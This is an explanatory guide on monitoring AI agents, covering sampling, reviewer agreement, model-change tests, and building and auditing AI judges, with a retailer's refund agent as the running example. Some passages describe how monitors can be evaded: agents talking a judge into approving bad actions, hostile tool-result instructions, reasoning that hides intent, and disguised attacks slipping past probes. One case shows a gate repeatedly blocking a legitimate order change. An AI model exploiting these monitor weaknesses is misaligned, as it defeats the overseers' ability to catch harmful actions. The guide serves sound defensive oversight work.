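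Auditors can use an AI model to define the strata without having to trust its judgments. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* groups outputs by the confidence that the monitored model reports. People check a random sample within each group, so the estimate remains valid even if that confidence is unrelated to accuracy. The retailer could likewise use an AI judge's scores to decide which conversations analysts sample most heavily, provided that they also read some of the conversations the judge passed.

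### When reviewers disagree

All of these calculations assume that the analysts label every conversation correctly. One way to test that is to have two of them label the same conversations independently. Suppose analysts A and B each read the same 100 refund conversations:

| | B: failure | B: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: failure | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A: no failure | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

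They agree on 92 of the 100. But two people who each picked ten conversations blindly would also agree on most of them, because most would get "no failure" from both. The expected agreement by chance is (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 82%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining gap the analysts close:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. According to *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), a common standard for strong agreement is at least 0.60, though the standard in many texts is 0.80.

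When failures are rare, kappa can be low even if two reviewers agree on almost every conversation. If A and B had each marked a different conversation as the only failure, they would have agreed on 98% of conversations with a kappa of −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports this effect in comparisons between AI judges and people who labelled rule violations by coding agents. The retailer should therefore measure kappa on a sample with many suspected failures and publish the four counts with it.

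How well reviewers agree depends heavily on the question. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two annotators of AI replies reached kappas of 0.85 and 0.89 on two yes-or-no criteria, but only 0.20 and 0.29 on two criteria with a scale of 1 to 5. Part of that difference arises because basic kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, two expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether a reply contained an explicit apology and 0.54 on what the model did with its original claim. Reviewers are likely to answer "Did the agent promise a refund that the policy excludes?" more consistently than "How good was this reply, from 1 to 5?"

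Disagreement between analysts can matter more than sampling error. In the table, both analysts marked six conversations as failures and only one of them marked another eight, so the failure rate in these 100 conversations could be from 6% to 14%. A third reviewer can settle the disputed cases, but only if the company has defined what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. The news organisation ProPublica found it unfair to Black defendants because of its false-positive rates, while its developer defended it using a different definition of fairness.

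Agreement also doesn't make the labels correct. Without the payment records, both analysts may believe a refund was issued when it wasn't. They should give their own verdicts before seeing an AI judge's, since it may sway them. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) checked an AI pipeline's labels for 1,000 research publications using a human reviewer who saw neither the AI's labels nor its reasons.

The rule of three gives too low a bound when reviewers miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harm. If reviewers notice only a fraction s of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). For 300 clean conversations and reviewers who catch half the failures, the bound is 2% instead of 1%. Marking good conversations as failures is just as serious when failures are rare. An analyst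 who does this for one good conversation in 1,000 would roughly double the retailer's estimated failure rate. Analysts should therefore re-examine every apparent failure, which takes little time because there are so few.

### Testing whether the model has changed

Statistical tests for change need no human labels, because they check whether a model's outputs differ from earlier or trusted ones, not whether either set is good. They are useful to companies that rent a model over the internet, since the provider may alter it without notice or can change its behaviour by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

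The basic tool is a *two-sample test*, which estimates whether two sets of outputs could plausibly have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used one to check whether companies hosting Meta's Llama models were serving the model that Meta had released. The test works like this:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts, and collect several answers to each from a trusted copy of the model and from the hosted service.
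2. Score how alike any two answers to the same prompt are. The function that does this is a *kernel*. The one in this test, a string kernel, counts the positions at which both answers have the same character.
3. Calculate the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which is the average similarity within the trusted set, plus the average similarity within the hosted set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets.
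4. Pool the answers, shuffle them into two new sets at random, and recalculate the MMD. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times. If the original value exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled ones, report a difference.

Suppose the trusted model always answers "sent" and the hosted one always answers "send". Answers within each set match in four positions, and answers from different sets match in three, so the MMD is 4 + 4 − (2 × 3) = 2. If both models had always answered "sent", the MMD would be 0. Real answers vary, so the shuffling is needed to show how large an MMD chance alone produces.

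With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. The alterations included compressing the model to save money and adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted services in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's version. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The test doesn't use a trained model to reach its verdict, since the kernel only counts matching characters.

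Later tests need fewer queries or are harder to evade. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Their test uses ordinary-looking prompts and asks each only once. It scores each answer by how highly a trusted copy of the model ranks each word, then finds where that score falls among the scores of the copy's own answers. If the models are identical, these positions are spread evenly from lowest to highest. A fixed statistical formula gives the verdict, but the test still relies partly on a learned model because the scores come from a language model. The auditor also needs a copy of the model, so the test doesn't work for closed models such as Claude.

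Chauvin and colleagues' method looks for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied, so that the model alternates between them even when set to choose the most likely word. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. The method needs no copy of the model and no learned score. On nine small models with known modifications, it achieved an AUROC of 0.90 at an estimated $2.20 a year for hourly checks, compared with 0.88 and $67 for the MMD test. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI that it had replaced an older Mistral model with a newer one. A search of 131 services found suitable prompts on only 78%, so the method cannot monitor every service.

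An agent's choice of action may matter more than its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools an agent chooses in a fixed situation. With its kernel, the MMD becomes the sum of the squared differences between the tool frequencies. For example, the retailer's agent might once have answered a test request with a refund 70% of the time, a replacement 20% and a handover to staff 10%. If the split is now 50%, 20% and 30%, the MMD is 0.2² + 0² + 0.2² = 0.08.

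### Tests that can run every day

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable if the retailer runs it once. If it runs the test on new data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, even if the model never changes. *Sequential tests* solve this problem, and many recent ones do it by treating the evidence as a bet. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the central quantity, the *e-value*, as the winnings of someone who bets that something has changed, at odds that are fair if nothing has.

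For example, the retailer could save the agent's answers to many test prompts at launch. Each day it asks the agent some of those prompts again and bets that the new answer is longer than the saved one, tossing a coin if they are equal. If the agent has not changed, each bet has an even chance of winning. The retailer starts with one imaginary dollar and stakes 20% of its money each time, so a win multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. In general:

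new wealth = old wealth × (1 + fraction staked × payoff)

The alarm sounds if the wealth ever reaches $20. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality). The retailer can therefore check the wealth after every bet, for as long as it likes, and the chance of ever getting a false alarm is still at most 5%. If the agent's answers become longer, so that the bet wins 75% of the time, the alarm will typically sound after about 40 bets.

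Answer length is a crude measure to bet on. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead, which doesn't require a trained scorer. After each pair of outputs, a fixed formula computes which features have distinguished the new outputs from the old ones so far, and the test then bets that the difference will continue. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) improves the choice of how much to stake, so the test detects real changes more often, still without a trained scorer.

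Other sequential tests do use trained models. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for changes in toxicity. A trained classifier scores each output, and a neural network places the bets. A tolerance setting keeps small changes from triggering the test. With the tolerance at zero, the test detected close to 80% of even the least altered models within 2,000 outputs, and false alarms stayed below 5%. A poor betting network makes the test slower, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds because no betting strategy can expect to profit from fair bets. A poor toxicity classifier is a bigger problem, because the test then detects changes in something other than toxicity.

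A single long-running bet can also be slow to detect a change. After months without one, the retailer may have lost nearly all its imaginary money, so the total would take a long time to reach $20 once a real change occurred. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting a new one-dollar bet at every observation and adding up the winnings. An alarm threshold of $20 now guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 observations apart on average, so an operator who wants an average of at least 1,000 must set the threshold at $1,000. The guarantee is approximate because the method estimates normal behaviour from a sample, but 30 examples were enough in the paper's experiments. These detectors rely on learned representations of text or on features that a language model proposes.

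### When the alarm sounds

An alarm shows that behaviour has changed, not that it has become worse. Zhou and colleagues tested their detectors on clinical notes that an AI system drafted at a San Francisco hospital before and after a known model update. The detectors picked up the change, but many of the doctors considered it an improvement. The new drafts were more concise, and doctors had to remove unnecessary material less often. In the work of Gao and colleagues, the MMD between two services explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a coding test.

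A test for change can also fail to detect serious problems. An agent that has mishandled refunds since launch will never trigger an alarm. If the retailer's serious failures doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations, only one more conversation in 1,000 would be affected, and a test based on 25 prompts would almost certainly miss the increase. One advantage of fixed prompts over live traffic is that a change in customers' questions can't set off an alarm. A test on live conversations might go off every December when people start buying gifts.

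To find out whether a change did harm, someone has to label outcomes. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) extends the betting approach to decisions about model updates, with a test that is designed to use labels efficiently. Simple random samples require too much labelling when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the retailer's analysts would have to read about 23,500 conversations from before the change and as many from after it, which would take one person more than 220 working days.

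## Building an AI judge

The exact checks did not settle whether the policy entitles the customer in the kettle conversation to a refund. Analysts can decide that for the few hundred conversations they read each day, but the retailer needs an AI judge to cover all 10,000 refund conversations. The retailer has to choose what kind of model to use, how to word the rubric, which evidence to supply and what should happen after the judge flags a conversation.

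### Kinds of judge

A *prompted judge*, which is a general-purpose model with written instructions, is the quickest kind to set up. It needs no training data, although its operator still needs labelled examples to test it. Claude Code uses a prompted judge whose prompt is a fixed template with space for three lists: the systems the user trusts, the kinds of action to block, and the exceptions. On the quick first pass, the model answers with a single word. The second pass uses the same text with a different final instruction, so it can reuse nearly all of the computation from the first.

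Changing a judge's prompt takes minutes, but it doesn't fix every error. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its judge had allowed, it found that the judge had usually identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

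A *fine-tuned judge* is a model developers have trained further on examples labeled with the correct verdicts. It can return a score without writing reasoning, so nearly all of its cost comes from reading its input. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes judges Anthropic trained to block dangerous requests, counts at most one output token (a word or part of a word) per check.

Training a judge takes many examples of failures, which are scarce. With one serious failure in every 125 refund conversations, the retailer's analysts would have to spend about 417 hours reading 12,500 conversations to find 100 failures. Anthropic instead trained its judges on synthetic examples based on written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.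 This version reads the request, then checks the reply in small batches as Claude writes it, so it can stop a reply partway through.

A *small classifier* costs even less. It may be a compact language model or something as simple as logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature of a text. Operators often use one to decide what a larger judge should read. In one version of Anthropic's system, a model about a third of the judge's size screened everything and passed on roughly 10%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a fast classifier that only checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject, such as biology, before a more expensive model examines it. This saves money, but any failure that the small classifier misses never reaches the larger judge.

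A *probe* reads the monitored model's internal state instead of its text. As a language model processes a token, it represents it as a long list of numbers called *activations*. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + b

The monitored model already computes the activations, so this sum is the only extra work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate small model, Gemma 3 4B, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found no detectable delay from capturing the activations of one request at a time. Probes can also score each token as the model produces it. In a replay of attacks on a model, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*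 (2026) estimates that stopping every reply its probe flagged would have cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%.

The difficulty is in combining thousands of token scores into one verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work behind the probes that Google now uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens, most of it harmless code. These are the results for three versions of a probe that learns which tokens deserve the most weight:

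| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single token | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens in a row | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores can hide a short attack among harmless code, while taking the highest score means that one odd token in a million can trigger an alert. The ten-token window avoids both problems. However, this probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

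A probe works only on the model it was trained for, so the operator has to retrain it when that model changes. If the retailer rents its agent's model over the internet, it probably can't see the activations.

An *agent judge* gathers evidence before it decides. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the judge chooses a check, runs it, adds the result to its notes, and either continues or gives a verdict. For the kettle, it might look up the order, see that the product is a kitchen appliance, search the policy for that category and find the exception. Each step adds cost and delay. In the survey's comparison, agent judges showed uneven gains on benchmarks that test agreement with human preferences, perhaps because those tasks leave little to look up. When every case needs the same three records, ordinary software can fetch them more cheaply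 and put them in a prompt. Agent judges make more sense when nobody can tell in advance which evidence will matter.

These are published figures for judges that companies have run on their own products or traffic:

| Judge | Where | False flags | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, two passes | Claude Code | 0.4% of harmless actions | "A small number of extra tokens" per action |
| Fine-tuned model | Claude, weapons requests | At most about 0.04% of queries | 150 |
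| Small classifier, then fine-tuned model | Claude, weapons requests | At most about 0.04% of queries | 28 |
| Probe, then fine-tuned model | Claude, weapons requests | At most about 0.05% of queries | 3.5 |
| Probe | Gemini, cyberattack requests | 0.7% of harmless coding prompts in a test set | Less than a 10,000th of a prompted model |

The compute figures for the three weapons judges are relative to an earlier Anthropic system, which is set at 100. Their false-flag figures are upper limits because Anthropic published the share of live queries that each system refused, which includes any correct refusals. The combination of probe and fine-tuned model ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the fine-tuned model, and the final score weighted the probe at 0.55 and the fine-tuned model at 0.45.

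The retailer has few labelled failures and nobody is waiting for the verdict, so a prompted judge is the natural place to start. *AI Evals* recommends developing the prompt with a powerful model, then trying cheaper ones and measuring how much accuracy they lose. It says the judge can usually be the same model as the agent, though the two may then miss the same failures.

### Writing the rubric

According to *AI Evals*, the most common mistake is to ask one judge to catch many kinds of error. "Was this a good conversation?" mixes policy, accuracy and tone, so a failing grade doesn't show what to fix. The guide recommends a separate judge for each type of failure. It also recommends pass or fail over a numerical scale, because reviewers using a scale agree less often and tend to choose the middle when unsure. For finer detail, a team can count how many yes-or-no checks an answer passes.

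*AI Evals* suggests reading at least 30 conversations and taking free-form notes before drafting detailed criteria, because reading real conversations changes what reviewers count as a failure. This effect is known as *criteria drift*. In the guide's example, a support agent correctly passes refund requests to a person, as the company's policy requires, but a reviewer might realise how frustrating the process is for customers only after reading several of these conversations.

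Suppose the retailer's analysts do this and write a first rubric:

> Fail the conversation if the agent gives a refund that the policy does not allow. Otherwise, pass it.

It covers one failure and has two verdicts, which is a good start. Two analysts and the judge then apply it independently to the same refund conversations. The judge passes the kettle because it was unused and returned within 30 days, and overlooks the exception. It also fails a conversation in which the agent only wrote, "I've asked our returns team to look at this." In another conversation, the agent promises a refund, notices that the order is too old and takes the promise back. Here the analysts disagree with each other, so the company has to decide what it wants. The second version settles these cases:

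> Did the agent issue or promise a refund that the policy excludes?
>
> FAIL if the agent issued the refund or told the customer they would get it, and the order breaks a policy condition or falls under an exception.
>
> PASS if the order meets every condition and no exception applies, or if the agent neither issued nor promised a refund.
>
> UNRESOLVED if the order record or the relevant part of the policy is missing.
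>
> Boundary cases:
> - A refund for an unused kettle fails, because the policy excludes kitchen appliances.
> - Asking another team to review a request is not a promise.
> - A promise passes if the agent withdraws it before any money is sent.
> - A refund outside the policy passes if the record contains a manager's approval.
>
> Quote the agent's sentence that grants the refund, if there is one, and the policy sentence that decides the case. Give a one-sentence reason, then the verdict.

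The quotations let an analyst check the verdict more quickly. Software can also search the conversation and the policy for their respective quoted sentences, and change the verdict to "unresolved" if either is missing.

The analysts then have to review their earlier labels. If one of them marked a withdrawn promise as a failure under the first version of the rubric, a judge that follows the new version would appear to be wrong on that case. *AI Evals* recommends having at least 50 passing and 50 failing examples to work out why a judge disagrees with people. Finding 50 failures by reading refund conversations at random would take about 208 hours, so the retailer might begin with complaints and reversed refunds.

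### What evidence the judge needs

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on what it can read. They gave the same judge the same outputs twice, once with and once without the material the outputs had to respect, such as a source document or the user's instructions. Across seven public datasets, they compared the verdicts with human labels, known answers or automatic checks.

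In one case, a user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its documents didn't contain enough information. The reply looked careful, and a judge that couldn't read the documents found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge could read them, it flagged the reply because one document gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

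Three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.565 to 0.587. With the document, it was 0.775 to 0.795. The judges ranged from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much, but a better model didn't make up for the missing document. If each of the retailer's 10,000 refund conversations takes 3,000 tokens to read and 100 to judge, the cheaper judge would cost about $12 a day and the expensive one $175, at the prices that Kumar and colleagues list. The retailer should make sure the judge receives the policy before paying for the better model.

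Adding material can also make a judge worse. On news summaries, balanced accuracy was 0.769 when the judge had the original article, but 0.618 when it also had a correct summary written by a person. With the human summary, the judge flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%. Many different summaries of an article can be right, and the judge apparently treated anything missing from the human one as an error. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer. For the retailer, this means that one ideal refund conversation is a poor standard for judging all the others. Giving the judge a source that belonged to a different question also raised false complaints, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

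Given only the source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, though it made slightly more false complaints. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and barely affected error detection. A small model that only tests whether one text follows from another, combined with fixed rules, found about as many errors as the AI judge in answers based closely on their sources. On summaries, which paraphrase more freely, the small model and rules wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones.

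Some of these detection figures are less certain than the balanced accuracies, because another model decided whether each complaint matched a labelled error and no person checked its decisions. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their thresholds. The broad contrast between judges with and without the source held up much better than their theory's numerical predictions.

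The agent's own words are less reliable evidence. Claude Code's judge reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the judge into approving a bad action, and the tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. Including both made the judge perform worse on the company's test of dangerous actions. When the judge read only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the explanations and tool results, though, the judge can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that number or made it up.

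Anthropic later gave the judge more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Mainly because of this, the share of synthetic attacks the judge missed fell from 12% to 7%. These results suggest that the refund judge, like the exact checks, should work from the company's own records: the order, the refund record and the policy clause. It also needs the customer's messages and the agent's replies, because the rubric covers what the agent promised.

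Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. *monitoring monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, treats this text as extra evidence but notes that it leaves out some of the computation behind an answer, so it may not be faithful. Reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action, but the judge still has to check the action when the reasoning looks innocent.

*AI Evals* recommends choosing what to include in the judge's prompt by removing one piece of evidence at a time and comparing the verdicts with human labels. If accuracy stays the same or improves, that evidence can be left out.

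### Acting on the verdict

A judge that returns a score needs a threshold, which depends on how much each error costs. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, since nearly all traffic is harmless. With weights of 50 and 5, the quantity to minimise is:

weighted error = (50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

Suppose one threshold flags 0.5% of harmless prompts and misses 20% of attacks, while another flags 2% and misses 10%. The weighted errors are 2.3% and 2.7%, so the first is better by this measure even though it misses twice as many attacks. A company that puts more weight on misses would choose the second.

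Setting the threshold also requires enough labelled examples. The method in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* sets one only if the labelled examples support, with 95% confidence, a false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. It sets no threshold with 23 good examples. By the exact form of the rule of three, even a threshold that flagged none of the 23 could have a false-positive rate of 12%. A limit of 5% requires at least 59 good examples, and a limit of 1% requires 299. The limit is also reliable only if later traffic resembles the labelled sample. In one of the paper's tests, a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% flagged 18.7% of good cases.

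Many operators use two thresholds. The judge passes everything below the lower threshold, flags everything above the upper one, and *abstains* in between, leaving those cases to a better model or a person. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide the 8% of cases their probe was least certain about, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. If the retailer sends uncertain cases to a person, the number of analysts limits how far apart the thresholds can be. One analyst reads about 210 conversations a day, or 2.1% of the refund traffic.

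A severity rating helps people decide what to read first. OpenAI has a system that reviews the work of its internal coding agents within 30 minutes, assigns each case a category and severity, and alerts a team to investigate. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reports that in five months the system covered tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, roughly seven a day. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. A small team can handle that workload, but the counts don't show how many problems the system missed.

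Some companies prefer to send the judge's complaints back to the agent so it can correct itself. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to prompts with requirements that software could check, such as a word limit. Before revision, the responses met 84% of the requirements. After the agent acted on complaints from a judge that saw only the responses, the figure fell to 70%. The agent had met 90 requirements it previously missed, but broken 331 it had previously met. When the agent was told to revise without any complaints, the figure rose from 84% to 87%. With complaints from a judge that had also read the instructions, it rose to 88%, only slightly higher than without a judge.

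The missing evidence also did harm in a more realistic setup, where the judge could read the user's request but not the separate requirements, much as it might lack a company's internal policy. Acting on its complaints lowered the pass rate by eight percentage points. Until the retailer knows how often its refund judge is wrong, a flag should go to an analyst rather than reverse the refund automatically.

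### Order, length and wording

When a judge compares two answers, it may favour the one it reads first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in several languages and found that they tended to favour the first answer on every criterion. The size of this effect varies by model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little order bias in several recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.6.

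The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises. This doubles the number of judgments and doesn't always help. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping the order lowered three models' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on deliberately misleading examples. The remedy doesn't apply to the retailer's refund judge, which reads one conversation at a time.

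Judges now differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers, as well as in how strongly. In *PRIMEAPE*, when judges chose a winner between two answers that people considered equally good, they picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. In *Judging the Judges*, the Gemini and Llama models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude preferred the shorter version. *Reliability without Validity* measured length effects about a tenth as large as those in studies of 2023-era models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, but this could worsen the bias of a model that already prefers short answers. It's safer to pad a few answers with harmless text and see whether the verdicts change. The guide also suggests cutting all answers to the same length, which is a bad idea in monitoring because the cut may remove the failure.

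The wording of the question matters too. When Kumar and colleagues asked a judge whether a response met every stated requirement, instead of whether it was good, false alarms on requirements the response had met fell from 55% to 41%. In *Judging the Judges*, asking for reasons before the verdict was the best single change for three of the models on the misleading examples. But further rewording doesn't always help, and Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their detection prompt without a significant gain. Running the same prompt several times won't remove a bias that pushes every run in the same direction. An easy safeguard is to rerun the labelled examples after every change to the prompt, however small.

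## Measuring what the judge misses

Rerunning labelled examples shows how the judge handles failures the retailer already knows about. It can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has labelled. To find those, people have to read conversations themselves and compare what they find with what the judge flagged:

1. Draw a random sample that includes conversations the judge passed, and hide the judge's verdicts, scores and notes.
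2. Have two reviewers independently list every defect, with the message where it occurred and the evidence for it.
3. Settle their disagreements and sort the defects into types.
4. Only then open the judge's output and count how many defects of each type it caught.

Suppose the retailer's analysts do this for all of its judges together and find 50 defects:

| Defect | Found by people | Flagged by a judge | Recall |
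|---|---|---|---|
| Refund that the policy excludes | 24 | 20 | 83% |
| Promise that the agent never carried out | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| Rude or confusing reply | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Customer's correction ignored | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 50 | 31 | 62% |

The overall recall of 62% does not match the recall for any of the four types. It would also rise if rude replies became more common, even if the judges had not improved. The judges caught none of the six ignored corrections, but with so few cases, their true recall could be as high as 39%. Even that is far below their recall for excluded refunds, so the retailer knows to look at ignored corrections next.

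Hiding the verdicts matters because people who check an AI judge's decisions can end up agreeing with it even when it is wrong, according to research cited in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) relates this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If the retailer's analysts did the same, they would miss the defects the judge missed, and the judge's recall would look higher than it is.

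Even careful reviewers miss defects, so the procedure needs two. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators read the same 80 conversations without the judge's scores. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9, with 8 in common. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. The second annotator found 8 of the first one's 15. If the second annotator found the same share of all defective conversations, there were about 17 (9 × 15/8). Together the two had marked 16, so they missed about one. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which discusses this method for incomplete logs, warns that it fails when the two lists are not independent. If both reviewers overlook subtle errors, the estimate will be too low.

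### An ordering agent whose gate caught almost nothing

Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, in English and Mandarin. The agent was in production, but a test program generated the conversations and favoured difficult situations, such as cancellations and complicated diets. An AI judge passed or failed each conversation on three criteria: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising the service. The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate gate gave the overall verdict.

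In one batch of conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them. In a batch of 100, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had flagged none of them. These samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for recall in the first batch is wide, from 6% to 55%, and the second result is compatible with recall of up to 14%.

The two results are not independent either, because the numbering of the conversations suggests that the first batch was part of the second. The paper credits the gate with both catches, but the gate failed nothing in the larger batch, so if the smaller batch was part of it, the gate can't have caught anything there. The catches may have come from a log of every low score from the judge. "One in five" is therefore only a rough description, but there is strong evidence that the gate missed most of the defects.

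Zhang and colleagues then looked at the judge's notes on 220 conversations, all of which had passed the gate. The judge had written 125 notes about suspected bugs, and a keyword search classed 114 of them as about order confirmation or cart contents. The judge had filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its rubric had no heading for either problem. Half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers identified across all batches were in areas the rubric didn't name, including safety.

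The filing didn't affect the gate, which never used the judge's scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded check. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it had failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded. It passed all 144 in which the agent had responded and the judge had written a note.

### Noticing, classifying and acting

A defect can go unaddressed for three reasons. The judge may fail to *detect* it, so its output never mentions the problem. The judge may detect the defect but fail to *classify* it correctly, by putting it under the wrong heading or passing the conversation anyway. Or the judge may do both correctly, but the surrounding system fails to *act* because the flag never reaches a gate or an analyst. More evidence or a better model may help with the first failure, a clearer rubric may help with the second,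 and ordinary software engineering can fix the third.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their judge detected most of the defects, which were then lost at the rubric and the gate. The logs directly support the conclusion about the rubric and the gate. The evidence that the judge detected the defects is weaker, because nobody counted how many of its 125 notes were correct. The judge flagged a possible bug in 57% of conversations, while the two annotators together marked only 20% of their sample as defective. If that sample was typical, most of the notes were about conversations the annotators would have considered sound. The notes could all be correct only if the annotators missed about two-thirds of the defective conversations. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the missing headings to the rubric and letting problems under them fail the gate, but they have not tested this. Connecting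 the notes directly to the gate could have blocked many good orders.

Classification also fails in other settings. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on grading students' mathematics, describes cases in which the judge named the student's key error and still gave too high a score. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted 300 faults in a simulated refund desk's records. One judge detected 257 of them but misclassified 74 of those. It caught all 50 cases in which the agent looked up the policy for an invented product, but reported 35 as use of the wrong tool. These errors matter little to an analyst who only needs a list of bad conversations, but if the retailer uses the judge's categories to send cases to different teams, many will go to the wrong one.

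Sometimes a judge misses something because the evidence never reached it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an AI gate that read only the first 800 characters of each tool result. In one case, the order's status was at character 950, and the gate rejected a legitimate change to the order five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. To tell this cause from others, the retailer has to store the exact text each judge received, its full output, the category it chose and what happened to the flag.

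### When the agent says it succeeded

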